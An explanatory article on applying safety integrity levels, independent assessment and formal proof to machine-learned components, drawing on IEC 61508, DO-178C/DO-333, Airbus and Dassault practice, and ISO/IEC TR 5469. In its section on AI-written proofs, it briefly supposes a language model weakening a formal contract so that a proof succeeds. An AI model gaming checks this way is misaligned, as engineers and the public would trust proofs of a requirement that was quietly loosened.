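# Certifying machine-learned components with safety integrity levels, independent assessment and formal proof

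## What integrity levels, independent assessment and formal proof each establish

Functional safety covers equipment that must act correctly to keep people from harm, such as an interlock that stops a blade, a signal that holds a train or a valve that shuts down a chemical plant. Engineers grade each protective action by how rarely it may fail, and they have someone other than the designer judge the evidence. For some software, they also prove mathematically that the program meets its specification. Developers now want to use machine-learned components in such equipment, such as neural networks that detect pedestrians, and it is unclear how far these methods still apply. Most of the difficulty is in specification. Programmers write conventional software to meet stated requirements, but a neural network learns its behaviour from examples, and often nobody has fully written down what it should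 do.

The central standard is IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in 1998 and revised in 2010. It covers electrical, electronic and programmable systems in general. Committees have derived standards from it for process plants, machinery and cars, while aviation has its own rules.

### From a hazard to a safety integrity level

A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of that harm with its severity. IEC (2010) defines tolerable risk as risk that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society", so the calculations that follow rest on a social judgement.

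A safety function is an action that a system must perform to keep a particular hazard at a tolerable risk. IEC (2004) gives the example of a machine whose rotating blade sits under a hinged cover that operators lift for cleaning. Hazard analysis, which identifies how the machine could hurt someone, might show that the brake must come on before the cover rises more than 5 mm and that the blade must stop within one second. Together, these requirements describe the safety function. Risk assessment then determines how dependable the function must be. It must be more dependable if the likely injury is an amputated hand rather than a bruise, or if operators lift the cover many times a day rather than once a month. In IEC's example, the function needs SIL 2, the second of four safety integrity levels. That level applies to everything needed to stop the blade: the switch on the cover, the circuit,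 the motor and the brake.

IEC 61508 defines safety integrity levels by bands of permitted dangerous failure. *The Safety Integrity Levels of IEC 61508 and a Revised Proposal*, by Hennell, Woodcock and Woodward, sets out the bands as follows:

| Level | Low demand: average probability of failure on demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
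| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A SIL 1 function in the low-demand column may fail between 1 time in 10 and 1 time in 100 when it is needed. At SIL 4, the range extends down to 1 in 100,000. Low demand means that the function is needed at most once a year. Functions that act more often or continuously fall in the hourly column, where Rausand and Lundteigen's *Calculation of PFH* places railway signalling and machinery. The scale ends at 10⁻⁵ per demand and 10⁻⁹ per hour because IEC (2010) took these as the limit of what designers could then achieve with a single system of any complexity. SIL 4 is rare in practice. The *Functional Safety Certification Program & Mark Guidance* from the certification company Intertek reports that factory machinery never needs SIL 4, since a machine seldom endangers more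 than one person at a time, and that SIL 4 belongs to fields such as nuclear power and rail.

To find the level for a low-demand function, an engineer divides the accident rate that people can tolerate by the rate at which the hazard calls on the function, a method that appears in Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*. Suppose that a storage tank would overfill once in ten years if nothing intervened, and that its owner can tolerate an overflow accident at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴ a year, or once in 2,000 years. Then:

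permitted failure probability = (5 × 10⁻⁴ per year) / (0.1 per year) = 5 × 10⁻³

The cut-off may fail on one demand in 200, which lies in the SIL 2 band.

The tolerable accident rate usually comes from a tolerable death rate. One exercise in *Answers to Examples*, an appendix to *The Safety Critical Systems Handbook*, starts with a limit of 10⁻⁵ deaths a year and a one in ten chance that an accident kills somebody, so the plant can tolerate 10⁻⁴ accidents a year. The process fails 0.05 times a year, so the protection may fail on 2 × 10⁻³ of demands, which again requires SIL 2. Inputs like "one in ten" are plainly rough, and the 61508 Association, a British industry body, accepts in *Functional Safety Assessments* (2019) that functional safety can distinguish degrees of risk reduction only by orders of magnitude.

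The required SIL also depends on the mode of operation. If the tank's protection had to act continuously, every dangerous failure would itself be an accident, so there would be no demand rate to divide by. Dividing 5 × 10⁻⁴ accidents a year by 8,760 hours gives about 5.7 × 10⁻⁸ an hour, which is SIL 3. A perception system that watches for people throughout a shift also has to act continuously.

### Why software gets no failure rate

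For hardware, engineers can often show by calculation that a function meets its band. Random failures, in which a part wears out or breaks, occur at a fairly constant rate and independently of one another, so manufacturers can predict them from counts in service. If a fault in a single device stays hidden until the next inspection, the average probability that the device will not work when needed is roughly half its failure rate multiplied by the interval between inspections. With a yearly inspection, the tank's target of 5 × 10⁻³ allows one dangerous failure per hundred years of service.

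A systematic failure comes from a fault in specification, design or code and recurs whenever the same conditions do. Software does not wear out, so all its failures are systematic. Systematic failures are also a larger problem than random ones. The 61508 Association estimates that at least 90% of failures in safety functions are preventable to some degree, which makes them systematic.

One could still try to measure software's failure rate by running it for long enough. *Functional Safety of Software-Based Critical Systems* (Ladkin, 2011) calculates that nearly 500,000 hours of operation without a single failure would support, at 99% confidence, a failure rate of one in 100,000 hours, which is only the threshold of SIL 1. The threshold of SIL 4 would require a thousand times as long, more than 50,000 years. Nobody may update the software during the trial, the inputs must follow the same distribution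 as in future use, and the testers must notice every failure. Ladkin saw no room for relaxing these conditions, because software has many points where a tiny change of input produces entirely different behaviour, so a slightly different pattern of use may produce very different results.

IEC concedes that nobody can in general quantify the probability of systematic failures. By convention, it still lets a developer who has met all the requirements of the standard claim the target failure figure for a safety function. For software, most of these requirements govern how people work, and they become stricter as the level rises. According to Hennell and colleagues' table of the 1998 edition, IEC made no recommendation on formal proof of code at SIL 1, recommended it at SIL 2 and SIL 3, and highly recommended it at SIL 4. It recommended testing at SIL 1 and highly recommended it from SIL 2 upwards.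 So at SIL 4 a developer would normally do both, though a proof can justify a smaller set of tests.

Hennell and colleagues objected that each technique finds its own class of faults, and that IEC gave no reason why the faults only proof would catch matter less at SIL 2 than at SIL 4. They proposed that every critical level use techniques that together could find all types of fault, with one such set at SIL 2, two independent sets at SIL 3 and three at SIL 4. They acknowledged that this still left no clear link between a level and a failure rate. Ladkin went further, arguing that nobody has reliably demonstrated that following the prescribed process causes better software, and that software quality depends on how well people do the work as well as on which steps they take.

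The 2010 edition named this grading systematic capability. An element, such as a controller or a piece of software, is graded from SC 1 to SC 4. The grade expresses confidence that its development guarded against systematic faults well enough for the corresponding SIL, provided that the buyer follows its safety manual. IEC (2010) grades the software techniques against this scale. The consultancy Kenexis stresses in *Systematic Safety Integrity* that systematic capability is an attribute of a device and never of a safety function. A SIL applies only to a safety function. An SC 3 controller wired to a brake that sticks does not make a SIL 3 function, and a vendor who advertises "SIL 3 software" is speaking loosely. According to a note in the draft third edition (BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*), IEC provides no final SIL statement for a part of a safety function. The draft also introduces classes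 of AI technology.

### Who may assess, and what a certificate attests

No instrument can measure the quality of software, so much depends on the people who judge its development. The IEC calls their work a functional safety assessment, which it defines as an investigation, based on evidence, to judge the functional safety that a system has achieved. In a typical assessment, as the 61508 Association describes it, the assessor prepares a checklist, asks the project team for evidence on each clause of the standard, reviews that evidence, raises queries and writes a report. The assessor recommends accepting the system, accepting it with qualifications or rejecting it.

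An assessor also has to ask whether the requirements themselves are complete, consistent and sufficient. The association, citing work by the UK's Health and Safety Executive, attributes almost half of serious hazardous incidents to errors in specification. It also reports that assessors commonly find requirements that omit details as basic as how fast the function must respond. The assessor also judges whether the developer made enough effort to prevent systematic failures, and the association acknowledges that this judgement is "highly subjective".

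IEC 61508 distinguishes between an independent person, an independent department and an independent organisation, and sets the minimum for each project in two tables. For design and construction, the minimum depends on the SIL; for the other phases, from hazard analysis to operation, it depends on how serious the consequences of a failure would be. In places the SIL table, which appears in Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments*, offers two grades and treats the more independent one as more appropriate depending on the circumstances. At lower SILs, separate roles within the company and peer review may be enough. At higher SILs, assessors must be outside the development organisation. Intertek's *A Closer Look at Clause 8 of IEC 61508-1* (2026) reports that many companies find out late in a project that an arrangement acceptable at SIL 2 is not acceptable at SIL 3.

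IEC guidance, reprinted in Omron's *Is there any correlation between the level of independence required*, allows a company to use an internal body as the independent organisation if that body's management and resources are separate from those of the developers. A small company may have to hire outsiders even when only an independent person is required.

Certification is optional. IEC itself certifies nothing and has no marking procedure to show approval of a product (IEC, 2005). It leaves this work to independent certification bodies such as exida, Intertek and the TÜV companies, some of which also act as notified bodies under EU law. At Intertek, the manufacturer applies and signs an agreement, then engineers evaluate the risk assessment and the claimed SIL and inspect the build. A technical review precedes the final decision. In *The 61508 Salesperson Hymn sheet* (2023), The 61508 Association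 tells sales staff to stop offering equipment certificates, which nobody demands, and instead offer the evidence of functional safety management that IEC requires.

A good certificate means that a named body has examined a product against a stated edition of the standard and found that, for a defined safety function and under listed assumptions, the product's hardware failure rates and systematic capability support a given SIL. It does not establish that the product suits the buyer's own safety function, or that another body would have agreed. Intertek's *What IEC 61508 Certificates Really Mean* (2026) describes a market with no single harmonised scheme, in which certification bodies interpret the standard differently and certificates vary in depth. Intertek sells reviews of other bodies' certificates, so it has an interest in this complaint, but its competitor exida makes a similar one.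 In exida's view, a bare certificate of general compliance does not satisfy IEC 61508, and the certifier should produce a safety case that lists every requirement and argues how the product meets it. Buyers should ask for the assessment report as well as the certificate.

### Specification, proof, verification and validation

A formal specification is a statement of required behaviour in a language with mathematically defined meaning, so that somebody can prove or refute that a program complies. A formal proof is the demonstration that it does, for every input within stated assumptions. A small example shows the strength of this and also its limit. Suppose that a robot arm must not move faster than 250 mm per second while a person is near, and that a programmer writes a function to cap the requested speed v:

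```
def limit(v):
    if v > 250: return 250
    return v
```

The specification of such a function is often written as a contract, which states what can be assumed about the input and what must be true of the result. Here, v can be assumed to be a whole number. The result must be at most 250, and must equal v whenever v is at most 250.

The proof has two cases, which together cover every whole number. If v is greater than 250, the second line returns 250, which is at most 250, and the other half of the contract does not apply. If v is 250 or less, the third line returns v unchanged, which satisfies both halves. A tester who wanted the same assurance for a 32-bit number would have to try more than four billion values.

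Suppose the requested speed is −4,000, which the arm's controller treats as full speed in reverse. The function returns −4,000, as its contract specifies, and the arm swings backwards at sixteen times the permitted speed. The proof is sound, but the contract is wrong because whoever wrote it forgot that speeds can be negative.

Engineers distinguish between verification and validation, the checks that might catch this error. Verification checks whether the output of one development stage meets the requirements set for that stage, and IEC allows engineers to use analysis, mathematical reasoning and tests. The proof above is verification, and the function passes. Validation checks whether the finished system meets its safety requirements specification in use. If that specification limits the arm's speed in both directions, a trial on the real robot will expose the error. If the specification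 also omits reversing, the system may pass validation too. The assessor then has the last chance to notice the error before the robot goes to work, and has to question the requirements to find it.

Ladkin proposed checking whether a set of safety requirements is relatively complete, meaning that it rules out all the dangerous behaviour that its own language can express. This check would have helped earlier, because the language of the contract includes negative numbers and the contract's author would have had to consider them and make a decision about them. The check does not cover dangers that the language cannot express, such as a broken speed sensor.

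A proof about source code also doesn't cover every step from the requirements to the running program. Ladkin would have developers show that the design fulfils the requirements, that the source code fulfils the design, and that the machine code on the processor fulfils the source code, since a compiler can introduce faults. They should also show that run-time errors, such as a division by zero or a number too large for its register, cannot contribute to a dangerous failure. Even then, the proof tool may be unsound, or the team may have shipped a different version of the design from the one it proved.

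Can an assessor turn a proof into a failure probability? Ladkin reported one attempt, by Bev Littlewood and John Rushby, for systems with two channels. Channel A does the normal work and is complicated. Channel B is very simple and can only bring the system to a safe state. The system fails dangerously only if both fail. Channel B is simple enough that it might have no faults at all, so the assessor estimates the probability that it is imperfect. In Ladkin's illustration, testing supports a failure probability of 10⁻³ for channel A, and rigorous checking supports a probability of 10⁻³ that channel B is imperfect. A further 10⁻⁵ covers causes that defeat both channels together, such as a misunderstood requirement. The estimate for the whole system is then:

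10⁻⁵ + (1 − 10⁻⁵) × 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

Together, the two modest claims support a strong one. About nine tenths of the remaining risk comes from the shared causes, so proving more about channel B would hardly reduce it, but understanding the requirements better might.

### What training a model means

Developers train a model on examples instead of programming it to meet written requirements. A model such as a neural network is a fixed sequence of arithmetic with a large number of adjustable values called weights. To build a pedestrian detector, developers collect street photographs in which people have marked every pedestrian. They run the model on a photograph, measure how far its answer is from the marks, and adjust each weight slightly to reduce the error. After a huge number of repetitions, they measure the error on photographs they kept out of training. The program that carries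 out the arithmetic is conventional software, and a team could write a contract for it and prove it much as with the speed limiter, but the proof would show only that the computer does the arithmetic correctly. The weights determine the behaviour that matters for safety. They also count as software under IEC's definition, which includes data, but no programmer chose any of them to satisfy a requirement, and no single weight corresponds to a rule such as "a person half hidden by a parked car is still a person". A reviewer therefore has no line to trace back to a requirement. The developers cannot easily write a contract for the whole model either, because they would have to define, in pixel values, every image that contains a pedestrian, and they used training because nobody knows how to write that definition. They have only an error rate on the photographs they kept back, which holds only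 to the extent that the streets where the detector will work resemble those in the photographs.

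## Airbus flight software, where proof replaced unit tests

Unlike with the pedestrian detector, engineers specify what each small piece of airliner software must compute before anyone writes the code. For parts of the software on the A380, the A400M and the A350, Airbus engineers wrote these requirements as formal contracts and proved that the code met them. The proofs replaced unit tests, in which a tester runs one function at a time on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. Standards differ on how far a developer may replace unit tests with proofs.

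### What the standards permit

Under IEC 61508, proof can reduce testing but cannot simply replace it. Part 3 requires developers to test every software module. A note to clause 7.4.7.2, in the wording of a draft by IEC (1997), adds that these tests "may be reduced in scope" where developers use formal methods, formal proofs or assertions, which are checks inside the code. The clause on integration tests carries the same note. CASS (2023), a British scheme that supplies assessors with checklists, keeps the phrase for the 2010 edition but lets developers cut module tests only to the extent that they can show the proofs to be equivalent to test cases for specific functions. Developers must still test properties such as performance. With a proof of the speed limiter, its programmer would not have to test which speeds the function returns, but would still have to test how quickly it returns them.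 CASS also has assessors check that testing is the main method of validating the software, with modelling as a supplement.

According to Escher Technologies' *Embedded Software Development and Verification to IEC 61508 with Formal Methods*, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 still reserves its highest recommendation of formal proof for SIL 4. Even a highly recommended technique is not compulsory, but a developer who leaves it out has to give a reason during safety planning and agree it with the assessor. Major European companies have repeatedly blocked attempts to mandate formal methods at SIL 4, according to *The development and deployment of formal methods in the UK* (2020). The UK Ministry of Defence's draft standard of 1989 required formal specification and verification of all safety-critical software, and the full version of 1997 kept the requirement, but a later issue recommended civil standards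 such as IEC 61508. The guide to the CASS checklists is stricter than IEC 61508 on this point, since programmers at SIL 4 are expected to work from a formal specification.

Aviation does not use SILs. Its software standard, DO-178, sets objectives that vary with how critical the software is. RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe publish it jointly. The 1992 edition, DO-178B, mentioned formal methods only briefly, as a possible alternative. The current edition, DO-178C, dates from late 2011 and has a supplement on formal methods, DO-333, which allows proof to be "the primary source of evidence" for many verification objectives.

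*Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, by Brown, Delseny and colleagues, gave the draft supplement's main condition as soundness, meaning that the analysis must never report a property as true when it may be false. The paper sorted the eligible methods into three families. Deductive methods build a mathematical argument, usually with a theorem prover. Model checking explores every behaviour of a model. Abstract interpretation calculates with ranges of values instead of single ones. For NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies*, engineers at Rockwell Collins applied all three to a flight guidance system to show developers and authorities what the resulting evidence looks like.

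In practice, "reduced" and "replaced" may mean nearly the same thing. Under the CASS condition, a complete proof of a function could replace most of the tests of what it computes. But the developer has to persuade the assessor case by case, and at SIL 4 the checklist still requires tests that exercise every condition in the code, or a recorded reason why they don't. Aviation developers, by contrast, know in advance what they must do instead of measuring test coverage, because DO-333 lists it.

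### Unit proof, step by step

A DO-178 project starts with high-level requirements, which describe what the software as a whole must do. Low-level requirements then describe what each function computes, in enough detail for a programmer to code from them. Next come the source code and the executable object code, the machine instructions that run on the aircraft. Unit proof deals with the low-level requirements. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy, Ledinot and colleagues from Airbus and elsewhere, 2013) divides it into three steps.

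Suppose a function receives airspeed readings from two sensors, A and B, and a flag for each sensor that shows whether it is healthy. The function must output one speed and indicate whether the crew can trust it.

In the first step, during detailed design, an engineer writes the requirement formally. One part lists which inputs each output may depend on. The other is a contract in first-order logic, a formal language with terms such as "and", "if" and "for every". The precondition might be that both readings lie between 0 and 500 knots. The postcondition might be:

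| Condition | Speed | Trusted |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor A healthy | reading A | yes |
| Sensor A failed, sensor B healthy | reading B | yes |
| Both sensors failed | 0 | no |

In the second step, an engineer writes the function in the programming language C, as on any other project. Suppose the engineer forgets to set the speed to 0 when both sensors have failed, so the code marks the speed as untrusted but leaves the old value in memory. A unit test would miss this if the old value happened to be 0, as it might be just after the program starts.

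In the third step, an engineer gives the contract and the code to a proof tool, one C function at a time. The engineer first defines the environment for the proof. The tool then computes the code's data and control flow, which the engineer compares with the design. Next, the tool tries to prove that the postcondition holds whenever the precondition does. It cannot prove this for the faulty function, because the speed would have to be 0 for every possible old value. Finally, the engineer studies the results to find out why any proof failed.

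Airbus also analyses the compiler's output, including the effects of the compiler's settings, to make sure that the properties proved of the C code still hold in the compiled code. Other developers can use CompCert, a C compiler with a proof of correctness. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) points out that this proof took the compiler's designers a massive effort but requires no effort from the avionics programmers who use it.

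Airbus began this work before DO-178C existed. Unit proof departed from the older standard, so the company presented it as an alternative means of compliance and worked with the certification authorities to get it authorised. Moy and Ledinot report that unit proof takes less effort overall than unit testing, even with the additional checks, mainly because the tool can repeat the proofs automatically when the code changes. They give no figure for the saving, and staff of Airbus and of AdaCore, which makes verification tools, helped write the article. The use of unit proof on three aircraft is perhaps better evidence that it is worthwhile.

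### Four activities in place of test coverage

Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests have run. If a line never ran, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the line serves no purpose. A proof does not run the code, so coverage does not apply, but the faults it would reveal can still be there. DO-333 sets four activities to find them, which Moy and Ledinot label cover, complete, dataflow and extraneous.

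Coverage means that every requirement has a proof and that engineers have justified every assumption behind it. The airspeed proof assumes readings between 0 and 500 knots, so engineers have to show that the sensors, or the code that reads them, can never deliver a value outside that range.

Requirements are complete when they specify an output for every input condition and the input conditions for every output. The three rows of the table cover all four combinations of healthy and failed sensors without overlapping. If the designer had left the speed blank in the last row, a simple check that each row includes every output would have found the gap. At Airbus, the proof tool checks that the contract specifies a behaviour for all possible inputs, and engineers then read the contracts.

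The dataflow check verifies that outputs depend only on the inputs the designer intended. It would also have caught the programmer's mistake, because the faulty code makes the speed depend on its own old value, and the design doesn't list that dependence.

Extraneous code is code that nobody can trace to a requirement. The proof guarantees that any code that can run affects the results only as the contract specifies. It does not find code that can never run, such as a branch for readings above 600 knots. No practical tool can find all such code without raising too many false alarms, so DO-333 leaves the search to review or other non-formal analysis. Airbus has an independent person read the source code to look for it.

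Airbus still tests how the functions work together. Its engineers write the high-level requirements in ordinary language, so the prover has no formal statement to check the assembled program against. These tests also cover timing and hardware behaviour, which a contract on C code leaves out. Brown and colleagues expected testing to remain mandatory and to be the main way of verifying executable code. An assessor can therefore rely on proof that each function meets its contract for every permitted input, but has only tests to show that the functions together do what the aircraft needs.

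### Dassault's robustness proofs

In 2004, a group at Dassault-Aviation, which makes the Falcon business jets, began experimenting with proof to study the robustness of flight control software. Robustness is the extent to which software keeps working correctly despite abnormal inputs and conditions. Engineers draw a graphical model, and a code generator turns it into C in units of roughly 50,000 lines. The model contains a few hundred assertions that must hold even when inputs are abnormal. About 90 percent of the typical assertions require a value to stay within an interval.

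Abstract interpretation suits assertions of this kind. Suppose an input x lies between 0 and 3, and the program passes x/4 to an arcsine function, which accepts only values from −1 to 1. The tool calculates that x/4 lies between 0 and 0.75, which proves that the function accepts it for every possible x. The method can lose information. For x − x, a simple tool subtracts one range from the other and gets −3 to 3, although the answer is always 0, so it may raise a false alarm. At Dassault, abstract interpretation proved about 85 percent of the assertions. Automated theorem provers, which reason about formulas instead of ranges, handled the rest.

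An expert needed about a month to set up the analysis and find a few additional assertions about numerically intensive library functions. A verification group independent of the developers could then repeat the analysis without the expert until the algorithms changed substantially. Moy and Ledinot put the saving at about one person-month per software release, so Dassault benefited only after the first release. The proofs replaced the engineers' manual justifications of the assertions rather than tests, which Dassault had already found would be a costly and inconclusive way to check for broken assertions.

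### Railways and Paris Métro line 14

If engineers also write the top-level requirements formally, proof can replace integration tests as well. The best-known railway example is Paris Métro line 14, which opened in 1998 with driverless trains. Its developers wrote the safety-critical software with the B method, in which engineers start from an abstract mathematical specification, add detail in stages until they reach code, and prove at each stage that the new version still satisfies the one before. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) reports that a signalling system developed with B now operates on more than 100 metro lines, and that the European standard for railway software, EN 50128, recommends formal methods at SIL 3 and SIL 4. *The CLEARSY Safety Platform* (2020) describes a railway controller whose developers went further than Airbus, replacing both unit and integration tests with proof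 and testing only for validation. According to *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (2020), other industries have been slower to adopt formal methods than expected, even though several of their standards now allow them.

### Assurance points in IEC TS 61508-3-2

IEC 61508 lists "formal methods" in its tables as if they were a single technique. In *The Use of Formal Methods*, Ladkin imagined a company that assigns the specification and proof of its software to a summer intern, who does a good job and uses the results for a university class. He doubted that the company would then have applied the technique that the standard highly recommends, and wanted assessors to ask about specific tasks instead. He listed 26, from writing a formal safety requirements specification to calculating the longest time a program can take to run.

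IEC TS 61508-3-2, a technical specification the IEC published in 2024 as part of *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, is more precise. It covers the use of mathematical and logical techniques to establish exact properties of software. It applies to software developed from a formal safety requirements specification, so developers must first state in a formal language what the software has to do for safety. The IEC defines a formal language as one with a fixed syntax, for which a computer can always decide whether a string of symbols is a valid sentence.

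The central idea is the assurance point, which consists of two artefacts, each software or documentation, and a property that can be proved of the two together. In the airspeed example, the contract and the C function form one assurance point, with the property that the function satisfies the contract. The C function and the machine code form another, with the property that both behave the same way. Successfully using some or all of the assurance points increases confidence that the software meets the requirements of its SIL, and the IEC counts this towards the software's systematic capability.

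An assurance point marks where a proof is possible, but the developer may not have produced one. The IEC warns that a full proof may be too complex or expensive for a developer to write and for an assessor to check reliably. An organisation without the expertise can hire specialists. *Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service* (2025) describes this arrangement for safety software at the physics laboratories CERN and GSI, which follow IEC 61508 because particle accelerators have no standard of their own. The specialists also provide the independence that safety standards require.

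### Wrong specifications and AI-written proofs

Suppose both airspeed sensors report they are healthy, but their readings differ by 100 knots. The contract requires the function to pass on reading A and mark it as trusted. The code complies, the proof succeeds, and the completeness check finds no gap, even though the crew may be relying on a badly wrong speed.

Moy and Ledinot, engineers who use these methods, acknowledge that errors in systems already in service tend to lie in the requirements rather than the code, and that formal methods cannot detect every missing requirement. For the same reason, *Proposal for Improving the Applicability of Formal Methods* (2015) called for IEC 61508 to require a check that safety requirements are consistent and relatively complete. The 2010 edition does not require this check.

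This is a good reason to keep other kinds of test, but not unit tests. DO-178 testers also work from the requirements, so a unit tester with the same table would expect reading A and pass the function. A trial with a pilot and real hardware, like those Dassault runs on its flight control software, is more likely to expose the problem.

Writing a requirement formally can itself reveal errors. Ladkin gives the example of a rule that nobody may shut the door after the horse has bolted. An engineer who formalises this rule has to decide how it applies if there are two doors, and whether the horse has bolted when it starts to move or only when it is disappearing over the horizon. Somebody must then check that the formal version is at least as strict as the informal one, which Brown and colleagues caution may be difficult when the two differ greatly.

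Language models can now write proofs that a computer checks, which is likely to reduce the work of proving more than the work of specifying. Finding a proof can be difficult or even impossible, as Brown and colleagues observed, but checking a finished one by computer is usually trivial. An engineer therefore has to trust only the checker and the contract, not the model that wrote the proof. A model could plausibly do some of the work that took the expert a month at Dassault, since part of that time went into finding assertions that would let the tool finish.

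A model can draft a contract too, and a tool can search the draft for contradictions and blank rows. But no tool can determine what should happen when two healthy sensors disagree, so someone who understands aircraft has to decide. A model allowed to edit both the code and the contract could also make its task easier by weakening the contract, for instance by adding a precondition that sensor A never fails. The Airbus process offers some protection against this, because engineers write the contract during design and have to justify every assumption. If proofs come to require little effort, most of the remaining work will probably be reviewing contracts.

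### The same steps for a trained network

*A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* uses avionics to indicate how mature formal methods for AI must become before developers can use them in safety-critical systems. It singles out automation and soundness, including soundness for the rounded arithmetic that computers perform. Better tools could provide both, but a pedestrian detector would still fail most of the Airbus steps because it has no specification written in advance.

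Its developers could write some contracts and prove, for example, that the detector's confidence always lies between 0 and 1, but this is also true of a detector that never detects anyone. To cover a useful requirement, they would have to state and justify their assumptions about the input. Two numbers are enough to state these assumptions for an airspeed reading, but for a camera, the assumptions would have to describe what streets look like.

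Completeness is even harder to achieve. The marks on the training photographs specify the required output for those photographs only. Even at 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades of grey per pixel, there are 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible images, a number with more than 24,000 digits. A million marked photographs specify the output for only a million of them. Most of the rest are meaningless noise and need no specified output, but nobody can formally define which ones those are.

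A dataflow check would confirm that the detector uses only the camera image. It would not show whether the detector responds to the pedestrian or to the zebra crossing under the pedestrian's feet, because both are in the image. The search for extraneous code also fails, because no single weight traces to a requirement, and a reviewer therefore has no grounds for calling one superfluous and another necessary. Going back to structural coverage would not help either, since a test with a single photograph runs practically every line of a typical network's code and so achieves almost full coverage.

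The check on translation is the one that applies best to machine-learned components. Developers can compare the network on the vehicle's processor with the one they trained. However, they often round the weights to fit a small processor, which changes the function the network computes.

A test on marked photographs can even be treated as something like an assurance point. The two artefacts are the network and the marked photographs, and the property is that the network gives the marked answer for every photograph. Running the network on all of them proves the property if every answer matches, but the proof covers only those photographs. To prove something about the next one, the developers would need to replace the marked photographs with an artefact that defines a pedestrian in general, as part of the formal safety requirements specification that IEC TS 61508-3-2 begins with.

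## How IEC 61508 and ISO/IEC TR 5469 classify learned components

Standards committees have begun to sort learned components by how far existing safety methods apply to them, rather than trying to write the missing specification for them. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 has no such scheme and mentions artificial intelligence in only one row of its software tables. Engineers often read that row as a ban on machine learning.

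### The "not recommended" entry

In Part 3 of IEC 61508, the table of software architecture techniques includes a row for "Artificial intelligence – fault correction". IEC makes no recommendation about this technique at SIL 1 and marks it as not recommended from SIL 2 upwards. The neighbouring rows list ways for a running system to cope with a fault, such as retrying an operation, continuing with reduced functions or reconfiguring itself. For example, if a boiler's pressure sensor fails, a program might automatically switch to estimating the pressure from the temperature and keep the boiler running. Nobody has tested the boiler in that arrangement, so caution is reasonable. The row does not apply to a network that looks for hands in camera images, because that network does not correct faults. Where the row does apply, a developer may still use the technique by agreeing a justification with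 the assessor.

Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, read the row as advice against AI for fault correction because of dynamic reconfiguration, in which a system changes its own structure or settings while it runs. They extended this to functional safety standards in general, which they treated as not recommending machine learning, partly because they counted repeated learning as dynamic reconfiguration. That classification is fair for a network that keeps learning in operation, but if the developers freeze the weights before delivery, the network no longer reconfigures itself.

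IEC 61508 accepts a target failure figure for software based on how the software was developed, because a conventional program behaves as designed if the team carries out every development step properly. This convention makes little sense for a trained network, which generalises from a finite set of examples and can still give wrong outputs after every step is done properly. The 2010 edition does not ban trained networks, but a developer who tried to follow it with one would soon get stuck.

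### Usage levels and technology classes

ISO and the IEC addressed machine learning directly in ISO/IEC TR 5469, which India adopted without changes as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). As a technical report, it contains no requirements, so nobody can certify a product against it. Its classification scheme, presented only as an example, has two axes, one for how a system uses AI and one for how well safety engineers can deal with the technology.

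The usage levels run from A1 to D:

| Level | Where the AI is | Can it lead to automatic decisions? |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety-related system | Yes |
| A2 | In the safety-related system, for example for diagnostics | No |
| B1 | Only in the tools used to develop the system | Yes, through the function developed with it |
| B2 | Only in the tools used to develop the system | No |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | – |
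| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | – |

A language model that writes the code for an automatic brake is at level B1, although it never runs on the machine.

Level C is easy to overlook. Recall the storage tank that would overfill once in ten years without a cut-off, and whose cut-off could fail on 5 × 10⁻³ of demands. Suppose that the owner installs a learned controller that saves energy by keeping the tank fuller, and that the tank would now overfill once a year. The cut-off itself is unchanged, but the permitted failure probability is now:

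(5 × 10⁻⁴ per year) / (1 per year) = 5 × 10⁻⁴

This is in the SIL 3 band, so the old SIL 2 cut-off is no longer good enough. To reach level D, the owner would have to separate the AI from the safety function well enough that the AI could have no such effect. A hypervisor can keep two programs on the same computer from interfering with each other, but it would not help here because the controller acts on the cut-off through the water in the tank.

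The technology classes depend on a list of desirable properties, such as robustness to small changes in the input. For each property, the developers look for methods to achieve it and criteria for accepting the result at three stages: acquiring data, learning from the data, and producing outputs. If existing functional safety standards supply these methods and criteria, the component is in class I. If the standards supply only some of them, but the developers can identify additional methods for the rest, it is in class II. If no adequate methods are known, it is in class III. The developers must also argue that their criteria together reduce the risk to a tolerable level, for example in an assurance case (a structured argument backed by evidence).

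The two axes combine as follows:

| | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels A1 to C | Existing standards | Existing standards and additional requirements | No adequate methods known |
| Level D | Existing standards | Existing standards | Existing standards |

At levels A1 to C, the scheme requires learning to end before the system goes into operation. Only AI at level D may keep learning during operation. TR 5469 thus retains the caution about dynamic reconfiguration in the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 but allows frozen networks. The grid does not include SILs.

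### One network in two classes

Suppose the manufacturer of the machine with the rotating blade adds a camera and a network that stops the blade when a hand comes near. The network acts without anyone's approval, so it is at level A1. But it consists of several elements that developers can assess separately, so it has no single technology class.

At the bottom are the processor and the libraries that do the arithmetic. A neuron in the network might multiply two inputs, 2 and 5, by the weights 0.8 and −0.3 and add the results:

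2 × 0.8 + 5 × (−0.3) = 0.1

A programmer can specify exactly what the library does, as with the speed limiter, and reviewers can check it with methods that IEC 61508 already describes, so it is in class I. TR 5469 gives the example of libraries in CUDA C++, a language for programming graphics processors. It also distinguishes the tools for training a model from the tools for running it. TensorFlow, a widely used training framework, is an off-the-shelf product and difficult to certify, whereas TensorRT, which converts a finished model into a program for the target machine, has a certificate.

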